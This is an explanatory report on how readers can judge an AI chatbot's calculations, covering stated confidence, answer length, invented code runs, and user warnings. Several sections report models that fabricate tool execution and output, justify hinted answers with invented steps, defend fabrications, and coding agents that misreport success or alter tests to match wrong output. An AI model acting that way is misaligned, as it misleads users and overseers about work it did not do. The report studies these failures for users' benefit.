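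Other experiments on people have had mixed results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes one in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites another in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance on wrong answers. The exact phrasing seems to matter a lot, according to research summarised in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026).

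### High confidence does not mean that anyone checked

Calibration measures how well stated confidence matches accuracy across a set of answers, so it can't show how a chatbot produced any one of them. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 sums with a stated confidence of 90%, and each gets 90 right. One wrote every answer without calculating anything. The other ran every sum through a calculator but copied an input wrongly in ten of them. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the 90% next to an answer doesn't show whether the answer was calculated or whether it is one of the ten wrong ones.

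High confidence doesn't show that a number has been verified, even when the confidence is justified. A model that almost never gets small multiplications wrong can deserve 99% confidence in 7 × 8 = 56 without running any calculation. The answer is then very likely to be right but still unverified. The true-or-false method doesn't verify the answer either, because it only reads the probability of one word and doesn't recalculate the number. A model might redo the calculation before it states a percentage, but a reader can't tell from the percentage whether it did.

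A chatbot's stated confidence also applies only to the question as the user typed it. If the food bill in the walking club's list was miscopied, the chatbot can still add up the list correctly and state 99% confidence in the total, with no sign of the error.

Showing people a model's uncertainty can discourage checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment that compared three ways of displaying uncertainty. One of them led people to click fewer links and search the web less, and they reported relying more on the AI. According to the paper, this may be because people used the display in place of an outside check.

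## Does the length of an answer or its working show whether it is right?

Wrong answers often come with longer text than right ones, but a reader can seldom use this to judge a single answer. The link between length and errors differs between models, and it exists partly because hard problems lead to both long texts and mistakes. Chatbot users also can't see most of the text that researchers have measured.

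### Three lengths

A chatbot's reply contains the answer, which may be a single number, and usually the working. Many models also generate *hidden reasoning*, text that comes before the answer and is not shown to the user, which can run to thousands of words. The user can see how long the answer and the working are, but can usually judge the length of the hidden reasoning only from a summary and the time spent waiting.

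Waiting time is a poor substitute for a word count because it also depends on how busy the company's computers are and whether the chatbot ran a search or a program. So researchers mostly study freely available models, where they can count everything the model writes.

Results for hidden reasoning may not hold for the working shown with an answer, because the model writes that working afterwards and can reduce several pages of false starts to three lines.

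### Sorting solutions by length

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, had four models solve each of 150 competition problems from MATH-500 three times. They sorted each model's 450 solutions into ten groups of 45, from shortest to longest. The table shows two of the models.

| Group | DeepSeek-R1, average words | Right | Qwen3-30B-Thinking, average words | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
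| 1 (shortest) | 141 | 80.0% | 483 | 93.3% |
| 2 | 192 | 91.1% | 652 | 100.0% |
| 3 | 246 | 93.3% | 1,013 | 88.9% |
| 4 | 322 | 93.3% | 1,674 | 77.8% |
| 5 | 403 | 84.4% | 2,043 | 75.6% |
| 6 | 534 | 84.4% | 2,412 | 75.6% |
| 7 | 758 | 84.4% | 2,901 | 71.1% |
| 8 | 1,359 | 80.0% | 3,887 | 75.6% |
| 9 | 2,580 | 62.2% | 4,961 | 68.9% |
| 10 (longest) | 4,525 | 44.4% | 8,898 | 84.4% |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% and fell to 44.4% among its longest solutions. Zhai and colleagues call the pattern for Qwen3 "essentially flat", which understates the change, since its accuracy fell from 100% to 68.9% before recovering. But Qwen3's longest solutions were more accurate than its medium-length ones.

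Suppose a reader rejected every solution in the longest group. For DeepSeek-R1, this would catch 25 of the 91 wrong solutions (27%) and reject 6% of the right ones. For Qwen3, it would catch 8% of the wrong solutions and reject 10% of the right ones, which is no better than rejecting solutions at random.

A limit on length may exaggerate DeepSeek-R1's drop. Zhai and colleagues say they capped each solution at 8,192 tokens (fragments of text), and a solution that reaches the cap before giving an answer is both long and wrong. But the cap can't have applied to all of Qwen3's text, because its longest solutions average 8,898 words and a word normally takes at least one token.

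Long solutions can also be right because much of the text is harmless repetition. When the researchers cut correct solutions short and made the model answer at once, it could still answer correctly without an average of 61% to 93% of the steps, depending on the model and the problems. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked where log *x*² is defined, its first step contained enough to answer the question, but it wrote 85 more, including some about whether "log" meant the natural logarithm. Zhai and colleagues blame training that rewards only correct answers, because it does nothing to discourage extra text.

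### Hard problems produce long texts and errors

Length can predict errors without causing them. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, regardless of how much it writes, but it writes more on the hard ones. Its longer answers will then be wrong more often.

| | Short solutions right | Long solutions right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 76 of 80 (95%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
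| Hard problems | 12 of 20 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| All problems | 88 of 100 (88%) | 67 of 100 (67%) |

Long solutions are right 21 percentage points less often overall, although length makes no difference within either row. Making this model write less would therefore not prevent any errors. Length would still be useful to someone who doesn't know how hard the problem is, because a long solution suggests a hard problem, but it would add nothing for someone who already knows the difficulty.

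Models write more on harder problems. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that responses to MATH-500 problems grow longer as the official difficulty level rises from 1 to 5. In *Too long; didn't solve* (2026), models failed more often on problems with longer reference solutions (correlation 0.32). The models never saw those solutions, so their own verbosity can't explain the link.

Official difficulty levels explain little of DeepSeek-R1's pattern, though. In Zhai and colleagues' results, the shorter half of its solutions were right about 88% of the time and the longer half about 71%. Among solutions no longer than the median for their difficulty level, 87.6% were right, which implies about 72% for the rest, so the gap hardly narrowed. But there are only five levels, and problems on the same level may differ a lot in how hard they are for a particular model.

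How well length indicates correctness also depends on the type of question. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how well length separated right answers from wrong ones, treating shorter texts as more likely to be right. The AUC (0.5 is chance) ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. The mathematics figures are better than those for stated confidence in the previous section, although the models and problems were mostly different. Each set mixed easier and harder problems, so difficulty could account for much of the result.

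On MATH-500, length distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well for models that wrote no hidden reasoning (average AUC 0.878) as for models that did (0.872). Users of the models without hidden reasoning could see all the text that Althoubi measured.

The amount of doubtful wording can also reflect length, because longer texts contain more of it. Counting expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but only 0.474 after Althoubi removed the effect of length.

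### Many attempts at the same problem

Comparing several attempts at the same problem controls for difficulty. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four models answer each question 20 times, then compared the attempts that had the shortest hidden reasoning with those that had the longest. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

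| Model | Shortest attempt | Random attempt | Longest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The researchers left out attempts whose reasoning reached the length limit, so unfinished attempts can't explain the gap. They also used a set of science questions, which makes 16 combinations of model and question set. The shortest attempt beat the longest in all 16, but it did worse than a randomly chosen attempt in four of them. All four models are now out of date.

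*ShorterBetter* (2025) reports a similar result for two small models. On problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, its wrong attempts were over 5,500 tokens longer on average.

In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 128 attempts per problem from two small models and found that the long attempts had typically started with a serious error, such as choosing the wrong method. They then cut wrong attempts short and had the model continue from that point. For most of these attempts, continuing from just the first 20% of the text made a right answer considerably less likely than starting again.

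According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length matters mainly for questions that a model can solve only some of the time. On those questions, accuracy was highest when an attempt was about as long as the average correct one or slightly shorter, and it fell when attempts were much shorter or much longer.

A user who has only one answer can't tell whether its reasoning was short or long for that problem. DeepSeek-R1-0528's shortest attempts at one competition's problems averaged 13,777 tokens, while randomly chosen attempts at science questions averaged 11,843. Reasoning of 13,000 tokens would be short for a problem from that competition but longer than average for a science question.

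A user who asks the same question several times can compare the numbers given as well as the lengths of the responses. With eight answers to each question, Althoubi found that giving shorter texts more weight was not significantly better than choosing the most common answer. Hassid and colleagues did get better results than choosing the most common answer by keeping only the three shortest attempts, a method Althoubi did not test.

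Matching answers can still be wrong. On MATH-500 problems that Qwen3-8B answered wrongly at least twice, two of its wrong answers matched 51% of the time on average with reasoning on and 38% with it off.

### When the attempts follow the same plan

Two attempts at one problem can differ in method as well as length. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to separate length from method. They had 25 models answer each question many times, then paired a shorter attempt with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model judged whether the plans matched by reading the attempts with the numbers masked.

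Length made almost no difference to accuracy for most of the models trained to reason when the plan was fixed. On MATH-500, the longer attempts of 13 such models were only 0.5 percentage points less accurate. Without this control, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252 for one model, Qwen3-4B. These figures are in different units, so they can't be used to calculate what share of the link disappeared.

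Holding the plan constant also held the question constant, which removed the effect of difficulty. But Hassid and colleagues found large gaps between attempts at the same question, so the choice of plan probably matters too.

Longer attempts did better in a few cases. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a family of small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, gained 1.9 points on MATH-500. Some models without hidden reasoning gained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; Mistral 7B gained 7.9 points. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged the MATH-500 plans instead, DeepSeek-R1-Distill still gained and the 13 other reasoning models still showed almost no difference.

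Wang and Reid also compared the extra text in longer attempts when only the longer attempt was right and when only the shorter one was. Checking, such as putting the answer back into the original equation, was more common when the longer attempt was right, most clearly for DeepSeek-R1-Distill. Restating or elaborating on a step was no more common in those cases.

A separate experiment also suggests that the amount of text matters less than its content. Wang and Reid gave six models worked solutions of various lengths to finish. Padding a concise solution with fluent but irrelevant text changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Accuracy was 2 to 25 points higher with a fuller solution of similar length than with the padded one.

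The fixed-plan result means wordiness itself does little harm, but length could still be a useful warning because a bad plan often leads to a long text. Pairing attempts with the same plan removes that effect, but someone who sees only one answer doesn't know whether the model chose a good plan.

### More reasoning can still raise accuracy

More reasoning can make a chatbot more accurate even when its wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones. *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about molecules, including how many atoms or rings they contain. Wrong answers were longer on average for all ten of the best models, but GPT-OSS 120B got 46.8% of the counting questions right on its high reasoning setting, compared with 29.1% on medium.

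Both results can be true because a higher setting lengthens the reasoning on all questions, while within any one setting the model still tends to write the longest reasoning for the questions it finds hardest. A user who wants accurate sums should therefore not choose a lower setting to get shorter reasoning, or judge answers from different settings by comparing their lengths.

In some tasks, longer reasoning instead goes with higher scores. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 out of 1 on the quarter of its attempts with the shortest reasoning and 0.58 on the quarter with the longest. The task involved no calculation, and the link between length and score was weak for every model tested.

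### What a reader can learn from length

Readers tend to trust an answer more when its explanation is longer, as Steyvers and colleagues found. In the studies of mathematics problems, however, greater length more often than not went with more errors or had no relation to correctness. DeepSeek-R1's longest solutions had the most errors, so a reader who is reassured by length will trust that group most.

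Short explanations don't necessarily make readers more careful, though. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge a chatbot's answers to 15 reasoning questions, with explanations of 42 to 150 words. Participants rejected an estimated 25% of the wrong answers with short explanations, 54% of those with medium ones and 31% of those with long ones. Only seven of the answers were wrong, so each figure depends on very few texts and the advantage of medium length may not be real.

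To learn anything from length, a user would need to know how much the model usually writes on problems of the same kind and difficulty, with the same reasoning setting, and how often it is right at each length. A developer could measure both, but most users have only a rough impression from earlier chats.

A link between length and correctness on one set of problems may be weaker on another. In Althoubi's study, length was less informative outside MATH-500 for all eight models, with the AUC falling by 0.079 to 0.220. This drop was larger than for almost any other signal Althoubi tested.

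Even with the right comparison, many wrong answers have an ordinary length. Of DeepSeek-R1's 91 wrong solutions, 66 were outside the longest group. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the lengths of right and wrong answers overlap too much for length alone to show whether a particular answer is right. An unusually long text from a familiar model may be a reason to check that number first, but a normal length does not justify skipping the check.

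## Can a reader tell whether an AI did the calculation it reports?

A reader usually can't tell from the reply alone. A chatbot that ran a program and one that only claims to have done so can write the same sentence, code and number. To tell them apart, a reader needs an execution record made by the software that ran the code. Even a genuine record doesn't show that the formula and the data were right.

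### Four ways a number can reach a chat

A chatbot asked for 36 + 59 may recall the answer from its training, work it out as it writes, run a program, or make up a number and claim that a program produced it.

The model's own explanation is a poor guide to which of these happened. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what researchers saw inside a Claude model as it did this sum. One set of internal steps estimated the answer, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which it had not used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing them.

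Language models that calculate in text fail more often when a calculation needs many repetitions. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), Ran, Ma and colleagues gave models problems in atmospheric science and compared answers written in prose with answers from code that the researchers ran. One problem asked for a particle's diameter. The formula for the diameter contains the diameter itself, so solving it means guessing a value, substituting it, and repeating until the result settles at about 151.6 nanometres. In one set of prose answers, GPT-5.5 without its reasoning mode stopped after the first substitution and gave 178.7. Qwen-3.6-27B wrote that the step needed repeating but didn't repeat it, and gave 160.0. A reader could have noticed Qwen's failure from its working.

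A false report of running a program can also result from the software around the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested 13 models in a set-up where the model writes a request for a tool, the software runs the tool, and the model then answers. Commercial models gave 469 wrong answers when no tool had run. In 462 of these cases, the model had written the request and the final answer in a single response. The software stopped when it found the final answer, so it never ran the tool, and the answer gave the result the model had predicted.

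The share of wrong answers that involved fabricated tool use ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for a small version of Llama. These rates depend on the set-up as much as on the models. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, called tools in 61% of its runs in that set-up but in 93.5% when it used its built-in tool-calling format.

### Looking for the calculation inside the model

Developers can sometimes look for traces of a calculation in a model's internal activity. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a problem that required the square root of 0.64, they found activity representing an intermediate step, the square root of 64. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, which Claude couldn't easily work out, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one.

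Claude also sometimes worked backwards when the researchers gave it a hint about the answer. Suppose a user asks for ten times the cosine of a large number and says they got 6. A model that can't work out the cosine can divide 6 by 10, write that the cosine is 0.6, and then multiply by 10 to match the user's answer. A reader who checks only whether each line follows from the one before will find nothing wrong. Checking the cosine on a calculator would expose the made-up value, unless the user's answer happened to be right.

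Other researchers have found signs of the same behaviour in several families of models. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option. Some models switched to that option and justified it without mentioning the hint. Simple classifiers, called probes, trained on the models' internal activity could identify these cases even when the written reasoning showed little sign of the hint's influence. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, report that models often settle on an answer before they write any steps. The steps may therefore not show how the model reached its answer, though the answer can still be right and the steps can still help a reader check it.

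None of this helps someone using a chatbot, who can't see its internal activity. Anthropic says researchers need several hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, and that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts. The missing trace in the cosine example is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that Claude didn't do the calculation it described.

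### How often do models invent a run?

In April 2025, the research group Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model and found 71 transcripts in which the model claimed to have run code outside the chat. This count doesn't show how common the behaviour was. O'Brien and colleagues quote the group's conclusion that o3 "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" and defends the fabrications when users question them.

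To find fabricated execution in their atmospheric-science answers, Ran and colleagues scanned for wording that claimed a computer had run a calculation, and flagged 26 responses. Two automated judges then separated claims of a completed run from plans and hand calculations. Two experts reviewed the remaining cases in full and confirmed ten fabrications. Eight came from ClimateGPT, a pair of models specialised in climate science, and two from Qwen-3.6-27B.

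Ten cases is a small number for a scan that covered about 21,000 answers, assuming each of the eight configurations in the audit answered all 436 problems three times in both prose and code, as the study's design implies. But ten is a lower bound, because the search could find only claims with recognisable wording and left out the models' hidden reasoning. The finding that only smaller models invented runs is also limited, because the prose answers that the study reproduces come from only three general-purpose models, of which GPT-5.5 is the strongest.

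Three of the confirmed cases show how the invented output differed from the real one:

- ClimateGPT-70B wrote a correct program and then added an invented grading session that approved an answer of 1,500,000. The program's real output was 0.000005, which was the right answer.
- In another reply, the same model printed two test runs that both gave 0.05. The second was supposed to be the square root of 0.0333 × 9.81 × 50 / 300. Anyone with a calculator can find that this is 0.233, which is also what the model's program really returned. The correct answer was 1.29.
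- Qwen-3.6-27B listed nine results, some with 15 or more digits, and said that the code produced them. When the researchers ran the code, the digits diverged from the seventh onwards. The model had predicted the output very well, but it had not observed it.

A reader can sometimes prove that printed output did not come from the code beside it by running the code or one line of it. Matching output proves less, because a model can predict the output correctly without running the code.

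Recent tests of coding agents, which have real tools and leave logs, suggest that the more common problem is now a claim that overstates what the agent's run showed. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared what 14 agent configurations said with what they had changed. Each task offered a shortcut that would make the work look finished. In 12 runs, most configurations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the available tests before their final message in all 288 steps where the researcher could check. Even so, the study confirmed 13 exaggerated claims across four agents. In one, an agent reported that its single test passed, but the program failed all three hidden tests.

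*AgentSWE* (2026) checked agents' final reports against logs and found nine that the logs contradicted, all of which claimed success. The logs contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure, so a model's report that something didn't work may deserve more trust than a claim of complete success.

### Do users notice?

Some readers seem unable to tell, but the evidence comes mostly from older chatbots. The chatbot in the conversations O'Brien and colleagues studied couldn't run code, but many users seem not to have known that. They treated it as a calculator in 85 conversations and asked it to run code or give the code's exact output in 84.

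The chatbot explicitly said it couldn't do something in 26% of the calculator conversations, 36% of those about running code, and 63% of those requesting images or other non-text output. The researchers counted refusals with a word search, which misses vaguer ones, and they excluded many users who were content to receive code. Still, the difference makes sense, because a chatbot that can only write text can invent a number much more easily than a picture.

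Users also had fewer chances to learn from failure. Judging by their internet addresses, about one in ten people who asked for a calculation or a program run did so again in another conversation, while nobody repeated a request for an image. This may be because a missing image is obvious, whereas an invented number looks like any other. O'Brien and colleagues note that people who saw a request fail may also have stopped using the service.

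A chatbot told one user that a neural network had 7,155,072 adjustable values and supplied a script for counting them. The user caught the error by running the script, which gave 6,565,536. When the user asked why the numbers differed, the chatbot blamed manual calculation, which it called "prone to human error".

Another user was playing a chess-like game and told the chatbot to pick moves with a random function. The chatbot reported that the function had returned 3. The user later asked whether it had called a function or made the numbers up, and after some pressing it replied that they were hypothetical. The user who received an effective temperature of 0.6 kelvin for the Earth went straight on to the next problem. The logs don't show whether people checked an answer elsewhere, so a user who didn't question an answer may still have doubted it.

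Users who asked a chatbot what it could do only sometimes got a correct answer. When one user asked whether the chatbot had called a function to make it run, it correctly replied that it couldn't run code. When another user insisted on seeing a program's output, the chatbot claimed it could run a "simulation of the code" in its own environment. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want products to show their abilities outside the conversation, for example with icons, and to show which commonly expected abilities are missing.

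### What an execution record proves

An execution record proves that a particular piece of code gave a particular output, but the number in the reply can still be wrong or unsupported.

The code may not calculate anything. A program that only prints 5,664.06 still produces a genuine record. Ran and colleagues guarded against this when they built their answer key by rejecting programs that contained the answer as a typed number and by changing the inputs to see whether the output changed. A chatbot user can make the second check by changing one input and running the code again.

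The code in the record may also differ from the code the user receives. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program worked on both of its test cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run.

A record can't show that the formula is right either. One problem in the atmospheric study required calculating a wind-like speed from the flow of heat at the surface, but gave only the average flow through a layer of air. Because the flow fell steadily to zero at the top of the layer, the surface value was twice the average. GPT-5.5's code correctly labelled the number as an average, then used it as the surface value. The program ran without errors and returned 2.80 metres per second instead of 3.53.

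An answer can also name a method it didn't use. Another problem asked how far away people could smell a factory's emissions and specified a set of values called the Turner coefficients. Among the prose answers, 23 used the Briggs formulas instead, and 21 of those called them Turner. Most got a distance of about 0.47 kilometres, when the reference answer was 0.54. This may be a confusion of two related methods, but a reader who checked only that the answer named the right method would have accepted those 21 answers.

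A program runs just as easily on wrong or invented data. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) added unsupported facts to school math problems and gave the problems to four small models. One problem asked for a total in dollars. When the added fact was that Jones was born in Ohio, one model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the added fact was that Jones sold each item for $3, the same model calculated 14 × $3 = $42. An invented fact that could be used in a calculation made the four models 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to say that the question couldn't be answered.

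Madiraju acknowledges that it is reasonable to use a price supplied by the person asking. The behaviour is more worrying when the price comes from a search result or another program, because then nobody has vouched for it.

Finally, an AI can claim more in its reply than the record shows. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported "All clean" based on a line showing that a check had finished, but not whether it had found errors. The paper recommends that agents state, for each claim in a report, what they tested, under which conditions, and what remains unchecked.

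### When the model checks its own result

A chatbot may say that it has verified its answer. If it has tools, this can be true and still be weak evidence that the answer is right, because the check may have the same fault as the answer. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied 249 wrong engineering programs submitted by AI agents that could run and test them first. The table shows what was wrong with the agents' own checks. One case could have several weaknesses, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

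| Weakness in the check | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of case tested | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested only a perfect cube, and its program failed on a distorted shape |
| Only general properties tested | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took symmetry and similar properties as confirmation that the method was right |
| Check shared an unvalidated assumption or error with the program | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a property of the material in both the program and the expected results |
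| Test or its interpretation changed to fit the result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
| Program changed after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna submitted an untested revision that gave an impossible negative value |
| Test too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed so large an error that an answer of zero would have passed |

These percentages don't show how often self-checking fails, since Hamdi and colleagues looked only at programs that were wrong. AI models assigned the categories. Three of them agreed completely on 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth decided the rest.

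The 28.5% matter most for a reader because more tests of the same kind would not have helped. If an agent misunderstands a quantity and calculates both its answer and the expected result from that misunderstanding, the two numbers will agree every time.

A separate checker can reduce this risk. Hamdi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write programs and Claude Fable 5.1 test them using the task description, without access to the code. They estimate that this pair would get a task right three times in a row 88.8% of the time, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each wrote a program alone in one attempt. Some of the gain probably came from the chance to run and revise the program, which the single attempts did not allow. Six of the pair's 85 programs were still wrong.

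A program can pass every available test and still implement the wrong rule. In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) had a model write programs for 120 visual puzzles, each with a few worked examples and at least one new case to solve. For 106 puzzles, they obtained a program that reproduced every worked example, but at least 38 of those programs gave a wrong answer on a new case. The puzzles are designed to make the rule hard to infer, so the failure rate would probably be lower for an ordinary sum, but a user who tests a program on two known cases still can't be sure that it uses the right rule.

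### Which follow-up requests give evidence

Suppose the walking club's treasurer asks a chatbot how much the club will have if it saves £85 a month for five years at 4.2% interest. The chatbot replies that it ran a short Python program and got £5,664.06. The treasurer can see the reply but no record of the program running.

| Follow-up request | Does the response show that a program ran? | Does it help to judge the figure? |
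|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | No | Hardly at all |
| "How did you get it?" | No | Yes, if the treasurer checks the steps |
| "Show me the code and its output." | Only if the software displays a record of the run | Yes, if the treasurer runs the code |
| "Run it again and let me open the record." | Yes, if a record appears, but only for the new run | It confirms the arithmetic |
| "Run it with 0% interest." | Only if a record appears | Yes, the result should be 60 × £85 = £5,100 |
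| "Which assumptions did you make?" | No | Yes, if the treasurer compares them with the bank's terms |

The third request is the easiest to misread. A block headed "Output" may be invented, as in O'Brien and colleagues' conversations, so it matters whether the product's software created it. If the treasurer can't tell, running the code in Python will show what it actually returns, but that result still depends on the chatbot's formula.

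The request with 0% interest can also expose a fabricated run. A common formula for the balance is 85 × ((1 + *r*)⁶⁰ − 1) / *r*, where *r* is the monthly interest rate. A Python program that uses this formula as written stops with a division-by-zero error when *r* is zero. If the chatbot shows that code and reports an output of £5,100, the number is right but didn't come from the code. An error message would be weaker evidence that the code did run, since a model can predict the error without running it.

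If the treasurer asks the chatbot what it assumed, the reply is only more text, but the treasurer can check it against other sources. The figure of £5,664.06 is correct if the club pays in at the end of each month and the bank adds a twelfth of 4.2% every month. If the club pays in at the start of each month, the balance is £5,683.88. If 4.2% is the yearly rate after compounding, which is how banks often advertise savings accounts, the balance with end-of-month payments is £5,652.76. Any of these figures could come with a genuine execution record. Asking the chatbot to verify its answer might not reveal a wrong assumption, because it could make the same one again. Only the bank's terms show which figure applies to the club.

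## Do warnings, rewards or a second reader make people catch more errors?

General warnings tend to make people more suspicious of right and wrong answers alike. A second reader can help, but mainly when they haven't seen the first result. Copying data twice and comparing the two versions catches far more errors than rereading it, though it takes longer.

A measure can aim to get people to check or to make their checks more effective. A note saying "please check this total" might make a member of the walking club add up the treasurer's list again, but the new sum wouldn't reveal that the food bill was miscopied. In the calculator experiments, offering a prize did not detectably make people more suspicious. Training helped journal reviewers only slightly, and only for a few months.

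### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways to stop people following a chatbot's bad advice. They recruited 400 people online and asked each to answer two difficult logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. Participants gave their own answer first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers mixed good and bad advice and asked people not to look anything up.

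Each person saw the advice in one of four forms:

- **Plain:** an answer with an explanation.
- **Disclaimer:** the same text, followed by a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information".
- **Highlighting:** the same text, with pink on words to which the model had given a probability below about 61% and red on those below 37%.
- **Answer withheld:** an argument for an answer without the answer itself. For the jars, the researchers removed the last step of the calculation, so people had to do it themselves.

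The table shows how often people made each kind of mistake when the advice differed from their first answer. For the jars, advice counts as bad if it was no closer to the true count than the participant's own estimate, and participants count as following it if they moved more than halfway towards it.

| Form of advice | Logic: followed wrong advice | Logic: rejected right advice | Jars: followed bad advice | Jars: rejected good advice |
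|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Answer withheld | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

If people followed advice at random, the rates of following wrong advice and rejecting right advice would add up to 100%. A lower sum means they were better at telling good advice from bad. On the logic questions, the sum was 90% with plain advice and 73% with the disclaimer, which was the only form that reduced both mistakes. Withholding the answer and highlighting did more to stop people from following wrong advice, but people also seemed to reject more right advice, although those increases were not statistically significant. Much of the effect probably came from people becoming more suspicious of advice in general.

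The disclaimer's success is surprising because it appeared under every answer and so couldn't show people which ones were wrong. Any real gain must have come from people thinking harder about the advice. The improvement could also be luck. It was only just significant (p = .04), and with three forms and two tasks there is about a 26% chance of at least one significant result even if no form works, assuming the tests are independent. The disclaimer made little difference on the jar task, and no form detectably changed the accuracy of people's final answers.

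Withholding the answer gave the worst results on the jars. People followed 45% of the bad advice and 45% of the good advice, so they were no better than chance at telling the two apart. Many may have skipped the last calculation and kept their own estimate. The share of good advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 55%. The paper gives p = .17 for this rise, which is probably a misprint. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, the rise is smaller, from 9% to 33%, but has p < .001.

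The disclaimer added little time. In the jar task, people who had to work out the withheld answer spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first attempt, as people who got plain advice.

Everyone could earn a bonus of up to 26 cents for right answers, so the experiment can't show whether money made people more careful. The bonus rewarded first and second answers separately, and Bo and colleagues point out that some people may have given two different answers to improve their chance of earning at least part of it. A badly designed reward can therefore make people change answers they don't doubt.

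### General and specific warnings

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision), which studies often conflate. People can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. All 18 studies in the review's table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. When a warning fails to reduce reliance, most of these studies can't show whether people ignored the warning or checked the answer and found no error.

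General warnings that an AI can make mistakes are among the easiest measures to introduce, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. In a study by Kıyak and colleagues, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. In a study by Spearing and colleagues, a general warning made people more sceptical of AI overall but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements.

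More specific warnings look more promising, though few studies have tested them. Cabrera and colleagues found that telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them find its errors and rely on it appropriately in three kinds of task. Such descriptions can improve discrimination by helping people decide which answers to doubt. For example, a reader who knows that a chatbot often fails at calculations with many repetitions can check those and leave the simple sums alone. But no study in the review compared different kinds of content, so it is unknown whether people are more careful with numbers than with other claims.

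### Who checks a chatbot's answer?

Some people check nearly everything, while others check nothing. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant diversity. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong about half the time. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button for a Google search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

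Eighty-two people opened at least one non-AI website for all six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 checked only some of the answers. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked. Checking was mostly a habit, so people did not focus it on the answers that needed it.

The table shows what went with checking and with accuracy, after the researchers allowed for the other factors.

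| Factor | Opening other websites | Accuracy when the chatbot was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trust in chatbots | Less likely | Higher | Lower |
| More familiarity with the topic | No clear effect | Higher | Lower |
| Thinking the question hard for a chatbot | More likely | Lower | Higher |
| More knowledge of chatbots | No clear effect | No clear effect | Higher |
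| Warm tone | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

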